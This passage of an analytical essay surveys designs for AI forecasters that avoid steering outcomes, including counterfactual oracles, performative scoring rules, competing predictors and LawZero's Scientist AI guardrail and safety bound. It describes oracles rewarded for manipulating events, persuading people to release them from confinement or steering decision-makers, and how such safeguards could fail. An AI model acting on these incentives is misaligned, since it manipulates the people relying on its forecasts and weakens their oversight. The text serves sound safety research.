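This account also applies to a forecaster that never acts. For example, two investment firms might buy the same forecasts. Staff at the first firm spend a day questioning each forecast, while staff at the second accept it within minutes and trade first. If the forecasts are good, the second firm makes more money, and the first has to speed up or shrink, even though staff at both firms can still reject a forecast.

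One argument for AI forecasting tools is that they give more people access to good forecasts. According to Alexander, hiring a team of superforecasters could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so only a few institutions did it. At $8 a question, the tools could let a small charity test its own plans or a local newspaper check a mayor's promises. De Neufville argues that a single probability was never much use to decision-makers, who need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so, and that an AI can keep answering such questions. On this view, people who can see the likely results of their choices have more control over their future.

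Firms have a competitive reason to keep people involved in forecasting if people and AI together forecast better than AI alone, and to remove them otherwise. The nine successful forecasters in Ming's study support the view that people still add something, but the 24 who deferred don't. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a large field experiment in retail in which fully automated forecasts did best over short periods with high uncertainty, while human involvement helped over longer periods in stable conditions. If that holds more widely, firms would first remove people from fast decisions, where people also have the least time to object.

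Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom the Astral Codex Ten essay quotes, predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is chance. Even if they are right, institutions might still hand the work to AI, because an AI that only matches a superforecaster is already far faster and cheaper, and those advantages may matter more to institutions than accuracy.

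AI has earned its reputation for forecasting mostly on questions about whether something will happen by a certain date, but decision-makers such as ministers want to know what will happen if the government adopts a policy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought it was still behind superforecasters.

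A correct conditional forecast can also mislead people about a policy's effect. Suppose cities tend to hire police when crime is already rising. A forecaster asked about crime in a city that hires more police should predict a high rate, even if the extra officers reduce it. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Ministers cannot replay real decisions this way. A minister who trusts an AI on policy because it predicted elections well is relying on its record on a different kind of question.

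Harford worries that people who get their forecasts from a model will miss the practice of working them out, a loss that better accuracy wouldn't fix. Planning exercises are useful partly because they make experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together, and Tetlock and colleagues have found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. Without that practice, people would be less able to challenge the next forecast, which is how Kulveit and colleagues would expect them to lose control.

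So far, though, people often don't defer to AI. Alexander doubts that AI forecasts will soon change politics, because people already ignore AI that could correct their mistakes. A trader who does this soon loses out to competitors, but a ministry may not suffer for years, and voters may never notice. The pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe should therefore be strongest in markets.

Alexander himself is an example. He asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centers. One gave 1 percent and the other 2.2 percent. His movement had just put much of its money and effort into getting such a treaty, and he decided that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He admitted that this looked bad, since he expected other people to be too stubborn to trust them. But if he and the other supporters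 had believed the forecasts and stopped funding the campaign, the treaty would have become even less likely, and the forecasts would have looked right.

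## Counterfactual oracles and scoring rules that do not reward influence

A forecaster asked about Alexander's treaty could keep its influence out of the answer by estimating how likely the treaty would be if nobody read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out how to reward an oracle for such answers. Other researchers have tried changing the scoring rule so that it doesn't reward steering.

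Even if a design removed all reward for influencing people, they might still come to depend on the oracle. An overseer who accepts every answer has little control, whatever the oracle's incentives are. Evaluating a design therefore means asking both whether it removes the reward for influence and whether it stops people from depending on the answers.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets the highest possible reward if it escapes its confinement, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. An ordinary oracle in this position would give that answer. Their counterfactual oracle works differently:

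1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. Usually people do read it, but only after the system has shut the oracle down with a reward of zero.
4. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the real outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

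The oracle can earn a reward only in the rare cases where its answer is hidden, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call erasures. It therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. An unread answer can't affect the outcome, so the proper scoring rule rewards honesty again.

At the bank where a high forecast sets off a run, this oracle would forecast 30 percent, the chance of a run without any forecast. At the bank where a warning brings in regulators, it would forecast 70 percent, and the true chance would then fall to 10 percent.

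Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct once read. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the forecasts that people read.

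Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads such an answer knows its premise is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to do. A regulator deciding whether to step in needs to know what will happen without a warning. But an investor who wants to know this year's profit and reads "6" gets a number that is too low.

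Training is also slow. If the system erases 1 percent of answers, it takes 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored ones, and users go without an answer 1,000 times. The erased cases have to be realistic. For example, to learn whether a medical treatment works, people must try it when they don't see the oracle's answer.

Rubi and Johannes point out that users who badly want an answer might respond to an erasure by rewording the question and asking again. The oracle would then be scored in a world where people had read a similar answer, which brings back the reward for steering. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting the question to another oracle after an erasure, but that rule is harder to keep the more an institution depends on the answers. Doctors can weaken a hospital hold-out set in a similar way.

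A competing oracle can undo the design even if users follow the rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people read its rival's. In the profit example, if one oracle forecasts 6, the other's accurate forecast is 7.8. The first oracle's accurate forecast is then about 8.9, and the forecasts keep rising toward the fixed point, 10.5. If there were several fixed points, the two oracles might settle on a harmful one. This limitation is serious because several companies now sell forecasts on the same questions.

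Rubi and Johannes also consider an oracle that predicts a world where no oracles can exist. That would prevent this interaction, but they don't know of a way to train one, and its answers might be of little use in a world that has oracles.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves the erasure into the system's planning model. The designer starts with a model of the real world and changes part of it. In the paper's introductory example, a game with two dice, the changed model has a six on every side of one die. For an oracle, the change removes the effect of people reading the answer. The system chooses the best answer for this imaginary world, then gives that answer in the real one.

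Users of Holtman's oracle always get an answer, but they never have a real case to check it against. Rubi and Johannes warn that when nobody can verify what would have happened in a counterfactual world, training may favor models of that world that are easy to predict rather than accurate. Users also lose the occasional practice at working without the oracle, so they would probably depend on it more.

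### A short list of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. In the extreme case the list is "yes" and "no", so the oracle can't write a message to persuade someone to release it.

The oracle's reward depends on what happens after people read its answer. If it is asked which company on a list of 100 will have the best-performing shares over the next week, it might get a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst and something in between for the rest. But if investors buy the shares it names, its answer can push up their price and so increase its reward.

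An oracle with only two possible answers can still do best by influencing events. Suppose it can say only "run" or "no run" about the bank whose depositors believe the oracle's forecasts. If it says "no run", it will be right 70 percent of the time. If it says "run", it will be right 98 percent of the time, so it does best by causing the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognize the problem and advise asking only questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. That is good advice, but following it requires knowing how people will react.

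The design has an advantage for questions with no obvious right answer, such as which of many research projects a funder should support. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out than the random one. The funder can judge the results subjectively, and the random project gives some evidence about the options the oracle rejected.

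Several restricted oracles can be dangerous together. If people judge that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, that judgment covers 32 possible messages. Two oracles that each supply 5 bits can produce 1,024 combinations, and one of those might be harmful. People would have to verify the first oracle's message before asking the second oracle for its message.

Restricting an oracle to low-bandwidth answers limits persuasion, but the oracle is still rewarded for steering outcomes. The restriction also doesn't address overseers' dependence on the oracle, and a bare "yes" gives them less to check than an answer with reasons.

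### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

If people want to score the forecasts they actually read, it helps to know how much dishonesty the score can reward. Oesterheld and colleagues derived an upper limit. For a yes-or-no event and squared error, the forecast p with the best expected score satisfies:

|p − q| ≤ s × |p − 0.5|

Here q is the true probability after people hear the forecast, and s is the most that q can move for each point of change in the forecast. In the earlier loan example, s was 0.2. The best-scoring forecast of repayment for strong applicants was 83 percent, which is 33 points above 50, so it could be wrong by at most about 7 points. Of these applicants, 77 percent repaid, so the error was about that large.

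If s were 0.01, the error would be at most half a percentage point. The limit is not useful for the bank where a run becomes far more likely once the forecast reaches 50 percent, because a tiny change in the forecast across that threshold moves the true chance of a run by 68 percentage points.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for yes-or-no events with a known limit on s, the right proper scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. But such a rule has to penalize the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake near 67 percent and a few cents near 50. An AI trained this way might predict badly where the stakes were low. If there are several fixed points, the rule still favors either the highest or the lowest.

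With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. Every scoring rule leaves some error, which grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the truth, where the largest possible distance is about 1.41. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

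Another remedy is to stop rewarding certainty by removing the q(1 − q) term from the expected squared error. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes doing this by scoring forecasts on an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities.

Two outcomes are enough to make such an estimate. Suppose two similar banks get the same forecast p, and let y₁ and y₂ be 1 if the bank has a run and 0 if it doesn't. If the outcomes are independent, the average value of

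(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

is exactly (p − q)². Forecasts of 30 and 98 percent then both have an expected error of zero, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the run. The dishonest forecast of 55 percent, which beat the honest 30 under squared error, now has an expected error of 0.18.

The outcomes may not be independent, because a run at one bank can easily start a run at another. The method can't be used for a treaty between the United States and China, because that happens at most once. This score also neither rewards nor penalizes the 98 percent forecast.

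### Forecasts for each option

Many forecasts influence the world through one person's decision. Hudson describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without the extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. The forecast with the best expected score for these patients is exactly 70 percent, so they don't get the extra care, and 90 out of 100 die instead of 20.

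The hospital could ask for a separate forecast for each option, as climate scientists do when they predict temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. In the hospital's case, the correct forecasts are 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it, and they stay correct whatever the hospital decides. This approach works if the forecast affects the patient only through the choice of care.

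But the hospital can score only the forecast for the option it chose. If both forecasts are honest, patients get the care, and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.16. If the predictor falsely forecasts that the care would raise the risk above 90 percent, patients don't get it. The hospital then scores the honest forecast of 90 percent without the care, whose expected squared error is only 0.09, and never tests the false one.

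Chen, Kash and Ruberry showed that strictly rewarding honesty in this setting requires choosing every option with some probability, so the hospital would sometimes have to withhold care that it believed would save a life. Hudson doubts that people could commit to this, and adds that making the probability very small would require an enormous amount of training data.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains why full deference is the difficult case. If the decision-maker always follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen option, the advice determines which evidence exists. Depending on a predictor therefore makes it harder to reward it for honesty. The decision-maker can't easily fix this by choosing the rules. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) finds that when a decision-maker chooses both the score and the rule for approving proposals, the approval rule that serves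 the decision-maker best removes the incentive to be honest.

### Giving the adviser a share

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, asked how a firm should pay an expert whose recommendation it always follows. The firm wants the best option and an honest forecast of how well it will turn out. One payment rule that achieves this is:

payment = m × y − m²/2

Here m is the expert's forecast of the firm's expected gain and y is the actual gain. In effect, the firm sells the expert m shares in the project for a total price of m²/2. If the best option has an expected gain of 6, the expert earns the most on average by recommending it and forecasting 6, for an expected payment of 18. Recommending an option with an expected gain of 4 would bring an expected payment of at most 8.

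Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from some edge cases, every rule that never rewards bad advice amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in this way. Such a rule can't also strictly reward accuracy about other features of the outcome, such as how variable the gain will be. If it did, the expert could earn more by recommending whatever is easiest to predict. In their example, the best option leads to one of several equally likely outcomes and a worse option always leads to the same bad one, so an expert paid for accuracy would recommend the worse option. If the firm consults several experts, it also has to stop them from betting against the project, because they could then profit from its failure.

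Shares remove the reward for predictability by giving the adviser a stake in the outcome. But people proposed prediction-only AI largely to avoid building systems with such a stake. Someone also has to define the gain. A firm can use its profits, but a government would have to put a number on everything it values. The libertarians and communists in the Oxford report were supposed to agree on an oracle because it needed only accuracy, but they would have to argue about values again to define the gain. Hudson notes that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker values or how honestly they can report it.

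Giving the adviser shares in the firm makes the firm's dependence on the advice more reasonable, because the adviser now gains when the firm does. The shares don't reduce that dependence, since the firm in this model always follows the advice.

### Predictors that compete

In Hudson's own proposal, which needs no definition of a good outcome, the hospital asks two predictors for forecasts and scores each by its accuracy minus the other's. Both face the same uncertainty about the patient, so the q(1 − q) term cancels. Steering the hospital toward a more certain outcome raises both predictors' accuracy equally, so neither predictor's score improves.

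This subtraction wouldn't help if both predictors gave the same false forecast for the extra care. Hudson therefore has the hospital believe the more favorable forecast for each option. Suppose both predictors forecast that 95 percent of patients would die with the care. Either one can gain by switching to the true figure of 20 percent. The hospital then believes that forecast and gives the care, and the predictor that still forecasts 95 percent has an expected error 0.56 higher than its rival's. Predictors don't gain by exaggerating an option's benefits either, because the hospital may choose that option and see the actual outcome.

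Hudson proved that at every equilibrium the decision-maker takes their preferred option and gets honest forecasts for it, and that no other kind of score can do this without treating some outcomes as better than others. So such honest forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

The proofs assume that all predictors know the true probabilities. Real predictors make different mistakes, and a hospital that always believes the more favorable forecast would tend to pick options that a predictor had overrated. With two predictors, averaging their forecasts also works in theory for most ordinary preferences, and would probably be safer in practice.

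The options also have to be specific enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what they would order. A predictor could still steer the professor toward a cheap dish by forecasting that they won't enjoy the meal. More detailed options leave less room for this, and Hudson shows that the predictors can search even a very long list efficiently. But the method doesn't carry over easily to a public forecast of a bank run, where thousands of depositors respond to the forecast, rather than one person choosing from a list.

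Hudson tested the competition in the simulation described earlier. The model competed either against an identical copy of itself or against a slightly different copy, made by randomly switching off parts of the network. In both cases, predictions became more accurate for all the actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving, whereas with ordinary training they had leveled off.

Another experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as training that ignored the effect of forecasts on decisions. Competing against the different version removed the manipulation faster and left the model more accurate, perhaps because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions. The results are encouraging, but the simulated world was a randomly generated neural network, and Hudson didn't test language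 models or real data.

This method removes more of the reward for steering than other scoring methods for decisions. It also works when the decision-maker always follows the forecasts, so it gives people no reason to keep exercising their own judgment.

### Choosing which world the model predicts

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes controlling a predictor through its inputs. It treats a language model as a predictor of what would appear in its data if certain other things had appeared there first. A user might enter an observation of a researcher starting a project, then ask for one from a year later. To produce the later observation, the model has to predict the year of research in between.

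Whether prompting a predictive model is safe depends on what the model infers from the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues worry most that it will predict the output of another AI system without the user realizing. For example, a request for an extraordinarily good research paper might lead the model to infer that a dangerous AI wrote the paper, and to imitate that AI. They propose choosing prompts that make a human author more likely.

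Prompts are an imprecise way to choose a world, however. A user can specify that a newspaper article reports an event but not that the event happened. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that receives the information that Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. The model might infer a move home to family if it has little other data on Hubinger, but an earthquake if its data show that Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area.

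This approach leaves the reward for steering in place and relies on training to produce a model that makes each prediction as accurate as possible without trying to make later ones easier. Hubinger and colleagues think this is more achievable than instilling other goals because prediction is a relatively simple objective. Rubi and Johannes think models may learn to report honest probabilities, because working out which answer would score best takes extra computation that brings no benefit on historical data. They add that nobody can yet guarantee this or test for it properly.

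The approach is also likely to make people more dependent on the model, because it is meant to produce work slightly beyond what they can do, which they would have trouble judging for themselves.

### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig accepts that answers will influence people, since that is why they ask. The concern is that an oracle with several self-consistent answers has to choose among them, and a capable system could use that choice to steer events. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each be accurate if the oracle gave it, so by picking one, the oracle partly decides what happens to the company.

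Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities computed by a fixed rule. The set starts with the chance of success if the oracle refuses to answer. The rule then adds the chance of success that would result from announcing any number, or any group of numbers, already in the set, and repeats this until nothing new appears. In general the calculation may never finish, but rounding the answers outward to a fixed precision makes it stop.

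Suppose the startup has a 40 percent chance of success if the oracle refuses to answer. Announcing 40 percent would discourage people and lower the chance. Announcing the lower number would lower it further, and the forecasts would fall toward 10 percent. Heitzig proved that the answer, reported as an interval, is then 10 to 40 percent. The proof requires that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, and that people don't react more strongly to a range than to the numbers within it. The interval leaves out 80 and 90 percent because forecasts that start at 40 never reach them. An alternative rule that includes every self-consistent number widens the answer to 10 to 90 percent in Heitzig's example.

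For the bank where high forecasts cause runs, the smaller set contains only 30 percent. The alternative rule would also include 98 percent, and publishing that could alarm the depositors. For the bank where warnings bring in regulators, both rules would include 10 and 70 percent, so the oracle can answer even though no single number is right.

The rule removes the oracle's choice among self-consistent answers. Heitzig suggests using it for that purpose in Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. A network would estimate how people would react to each possible answer, and a separate search would apply the rule. Training would reward the network only for accuracy, regardless of which answer the search selected. However, people react only to the answer the oracle publishes, so the network's estimates for the other answers go untested. Heitzig lists this as an open problem.

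A reader has more to decide when given a range instead of a single number. A founder who is told "10 to 90 percent" has to rely on her own judgment or other evidence, though she might instead ask a different oracle that gives a single number.

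## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, wants to train a predictor without ever grading it on anything its answers could affect. Most of the scoring designs instead change how people grade a forecaster whose answers can affect the outcome.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) called this design Scientist AI. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They suggested using it to help human scientists, to check the actions of AI agents, and to help researchers build more capable AI safely. Bengio then founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it.

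In mid-2026 LawZero published a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In this version of Scientist AI, developers rewrite the training data, train the predictor, and then surround it with code that selects which answers to release.

### From claims to probabilities

A language model that learns to continue ordinary text can pick up the writers' mistakes and goals along with the facts. LawZero's first stage, called contextualization, rewrites each piece of text as a true statement. It records measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and almost everything else as communication acts, which state that someone made a claim at a certain time and place. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat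 the claim, while a model trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who make it.

The second stage trains a predictor, Q, to estimate the probability that a statement y is true in a context x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, Pₙ, the probabilities that result from giving every possible explanation of the world an initial weight, then adjusting each weight by how well the explanation fits the n records in the dataset.

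Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose the probability that it is safe starts at 50 percent, and the company would say so 99 percent of the time if it were true and 90 percent of the time if it weren't. The statement raises the probability only to 52 percent. If the product then passed an independent test that 95 percent of safe products and 10 percent of unsafe ones pass, the probability would rise to 91 percent.

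Nobody has measured most of the things people want to ask about. So whenever the data contain a claim that x, training makes the system consider "x is true" as one possible explanation for the claim. Users can then ask whether x is true, rather than what a person would say about x. A component called the Explainer suggests other explanations, and Q estimates how likely each one is.

In the third stage, a deployment layer called the scaffold checks each answer before releasing it. The designers name a harmful event, H, and the scaffold asks Q how likely H is if the answer goes out and how likely it is otherwise. The scaffold withholds the answer if

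log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld) ≥ α

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)) and α is a threshold that people choose. This check is the guardrail.

In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55 percent chance that they would. The guardrail estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so it withholds the answer. But its decision depends on how much the answer adds to the risk. If the chance of harm were already 29 percent without the answer, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by only about 0.05, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would allow it.

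### What training may not use

The central rule, consequence-invariant training, is that developers may not reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and comparing saved versions of the model by their error after deployment. In the earlier bank example, such a comparison would favor the version that causes runs. Developers must instead choose among versions using the fixed training data.

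In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explains why the ban has to cover anticipated results as well as actual ones. A system trained to reduce its future errors could reduce them by giving a biased answer now, such as one that persuades engineers to provide more computing power.

The predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. LawZero compares the danger that it will make its own predictions come true to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly for Brazil. If training scores only predictions about a fixed set of past matches, deliberately losing the next match can't improve the score.

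The formal paper also states the rule mathematically, in terms of swapping futures that the initial weights treat as equally likely. In a simplified version of its example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. If the predictor publishes a forecast between 25 and 75 percent for a step to the right, that forecast becomes the actual probability. A predictor could steer the marker to +5 by forecasting 75 percent whenever the marker is below 5 and 25 percent whenever it is above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because its forecasts on the two sides of zero must mirror each other. If it forecasts 75 percent at −3, it must forecast 25 percent at +3.

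However, a predictor that steers the marker to zero passes this test, since its forecasts are already symmetrical. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyze. A bank run and a quiet month aren't symmetrical, so the formal rule may do little to stop a predictor from favoring one. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to check whether a system follows the rule by watching its answers.

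LawZero argues that training never rewards Q for influencing the world, and that Q keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder. This is its reply to the common objection that any sufficiently capable system that minimizes error will learn to influence the world anyway. If this is right, a predictor that steers people could arise only by accident, and the paper's main theorem is about how likely that is.

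### The safety bound

The theorem calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. At every step of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The paper defines the two factors by sorting all possible predictors into bands by training error, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

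If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof is easy, since it applies these limits within each band and averages over the bands, but showing that the two factors are small is hard.

On R_shell, LawZero argues that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to miss 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. I expect such mistakes to be correlated in a neural network. A predictor that underestimates the danger of one kind of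 flattery might miss all 10,000 messages for that reason alone, so predictors that miss them all could be far more common than the calculation suggests.

C_bad matters because the rarity of dangerous predictors before training is no protection if training leads to them. Bengio uses the game of Go to show how rare successful plans are. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 good moves, random play wins with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. But Go programs routinely play well, because their training rewards winning. Consequence-invariant training removes that kind of reward, which is a good reason to expect a lower C_bad. Dangerous predictors might still share some feature that training favors for another reason, so the theorem has to assume a limit on C_bad rather than prove one.

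Nobody can directly calculate either factor. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't just generate some and count how many of the accurate ones are dangerous. The paper suggests searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow band of training error. Finding many would show that R_shell is large, but finding none wouldn't show that it is small.

The safety case also assumes that the ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment. Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure this. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the threshold is 0.05. Every answer passes, but if the effects add up, a one-in-a-million risk becomes about 2 percent. The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's own estimates, so a hazard that the data don't reveal counts as safe.

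### Choosing among answers that come true

When a forecast affects its own outcome, the scaffold looks for fixed points by asking Q what would follow each possible forecast. A forecast q is self-consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where "do" marks something the system does, as opposed to something it observes.

LawZero's treatment of this problem has changed. The 2025 proposal suggested predicting as if the system didn't exist or had no effect, much like a counterfactual oracle, and withholding answers that would sway elections. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing among self-consistent answers without regard to their consequences, for instance by picking the one that makes the fewest commitments about the future. The formal paper instead lets the scaffold choose by "explicit, audited criteria", which may include a lower chance of harm.

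These rules can give very different results. In the bank run that Oesterheld and colleagues modeled, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent were all self-consistent. If committing the least means staying closest to 50 percent, the system publishes 60 percent under the March rule. Under a rule that minimizes harm, it publishes 10 percent, and a run is one-sixth as likely. The second rule is better for the depositors, but under it the system chooses the future it prefers by a standard someone has given it.

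Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent, as in the bank example, where a warning brings in regulators. The paper lets the scaffold publish the forecast that comes closest to being right, which in this case is just under 50 percent. That forecast would be wrong by about 20 points because the risk would stay at 70 percent. A scaffold that minimized harm could instead publish 50 percent, which would be wrong by 40 points but would cut the risk to 10 percent. The paper accepts both criteria, so an auditor could approve either system.

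In a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes an election in which people trust an AI so much that whichever candidate it predicts will win does win. He says the guardrail would handle this case. But the guardrail can't choose the less harmful forecast without an estimate of which candidate would do more harm, and if it withholds the forecast, users get no answer.

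So it matters who sets the criteria. In the interview, Bengio calls the acceptable level of risk "something that society decides", and in the 2025 talk he says the definition of harm should be a social choice, ideally a democratic one. Lu and Bengio also leave these decisions to humans. The formal paper leaves them to the system's designers, and says that a definition of harm that could withstand heavy optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. None of this establishes a procedure for making the choice. An audit can show that the scaffold follows its criteria, but people who lost an election would also want to know who wrote those criteria.

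### Hidden knowledge and public advice

A network might represent internally that a plan is dangerous but still answer as a human expert would, because its training data mostly record what humans said. Researchers call the problem of extracting this internal knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

Bengio's partial answer is to have the system label a statement true or false only when Q's probability is close to 1 or 0, and otherwise label it "unknown". He argues that with enough data and computing power, the confident answers will be reliable, although the system may label some statements "unknown" that it could have worked out. A guardrail can handle this by treating "unknown" as a reason to refuse. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so the guardrail checks whether the probability of harm lies in a given range, which does have a definite answer.

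When asked which part of the program might be hardest, Bengio mentioned that the meaning of these statements could drift. For example, the model might come to use "this drug is safe" to mean "regulators call this drug safe", which would fit most records about as well. The formal paper argues that a wrong meaning would conflict with measurements, paraphrases and contradictions elsewhere in the data. This argument is persuasive for drugs, which people test, but less so for questions about motives or politics, where the data consist almost entirely of claims. The paper also concedes that a network could hold beliefs it can't express in words.

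Even an honest predictor can help an attacker. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove that an AI advising both a defender and an attacker can't always tell the defender enough to find their best strategy without also telling the attacker enough to find theirs. The proof concerns games in which both sides' best strategies are hard to compute, but knowing one makes the other much easier to work out.

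In a simpler example from the paper, two players each search one of two places for a treasure and share it if they both find it. Without advice, each can expect half the treasure. If only the defender learns where it is, the defender can expect three-quarters, but if both learn, each can again expect half.

The problem applies to any predictor that gives everyone the same answer, although the theorem isn't about Scientist AI, which the paper mentions only in its discussion. A poisoner and a doctor treating a poisoning could ask the same question about a toxin. To help only the doctor, the system needs information about who is asking. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that LawZero will have to restrict access. Mattsson and colleagues point out that access to an oracle could be a powerful resource, so deciding who gets it raises its own problems.

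Withholding answers can also backfire. In another of their games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an AI on the defender's side can prove which. Without the AI, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender's payoff is 2. When the AI is present, it says so if the defender is strong, so the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls to −3.5.

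A bank forecaster that publishes reassuring forecasts and withholds alarming ones could cause a run the same way. LawZero's guardrail compares each answer with silence, which it treats as the cautious choice. According to the formal paper, settings where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis.

Mattsson and colleagues also doubt that there would be only one oracle for long. LawZero's bound covers one predictor, and LawZero leaves how several would interact to future work.

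### Retraining and dependence

LawZero's rule prevents a predictor's answers from affecting its own training within a single training run. The answers can still affect the next run, because the formal paper allows later datasets to include the observed consequences of earlier answers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to learn from new data that its use produces.

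This could still work better than the retraining that went wrong in the hospital simulations. If the records show which forecast each bank received, the next predictor can learn that runs followed forecasts of 98 percent much more often than forecasts of 30 percent. The records have to include both, because if every bank received a forecast of 98 percent, the predictor would have to infer from other evidence what happens without that forecast. LawZero's paper suggests adding small, deliberate experiments in which predictions affect results. These could teach a model that forecasts have effects, but they might not show how a particular bank's depositors react. To measure that reaction, the developers would need something like the hospital's hold-out set, with some banks receiving no forecast.

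People also choose among predictors after training ends. The rule stops a developer from picking the version with the best record in use, but clients can still choose the company with the best record. The market selection Hudson described could therefore favor steering even if every company followed the rule.

Bengio's plan relies on people choosing what proves useful. LawZero would show on a small scale that its method improves honesty without reducing capability, and companies or governments would then pay for larger models. If they judge the models on old records, their choices needn't reward models for steering outcomes. But a company deciding whether to buy a forecaster will probably look at how it performed for other clients, where its forecasts could have influenced the results.

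Competition could weaken the guardrail too. Mattsson and colleagues note that market pressure discourages deliberately limiting what a well-meaning user can get from an AI. A supplier that lost customers because its system often refused to answer could raise α without retraining.

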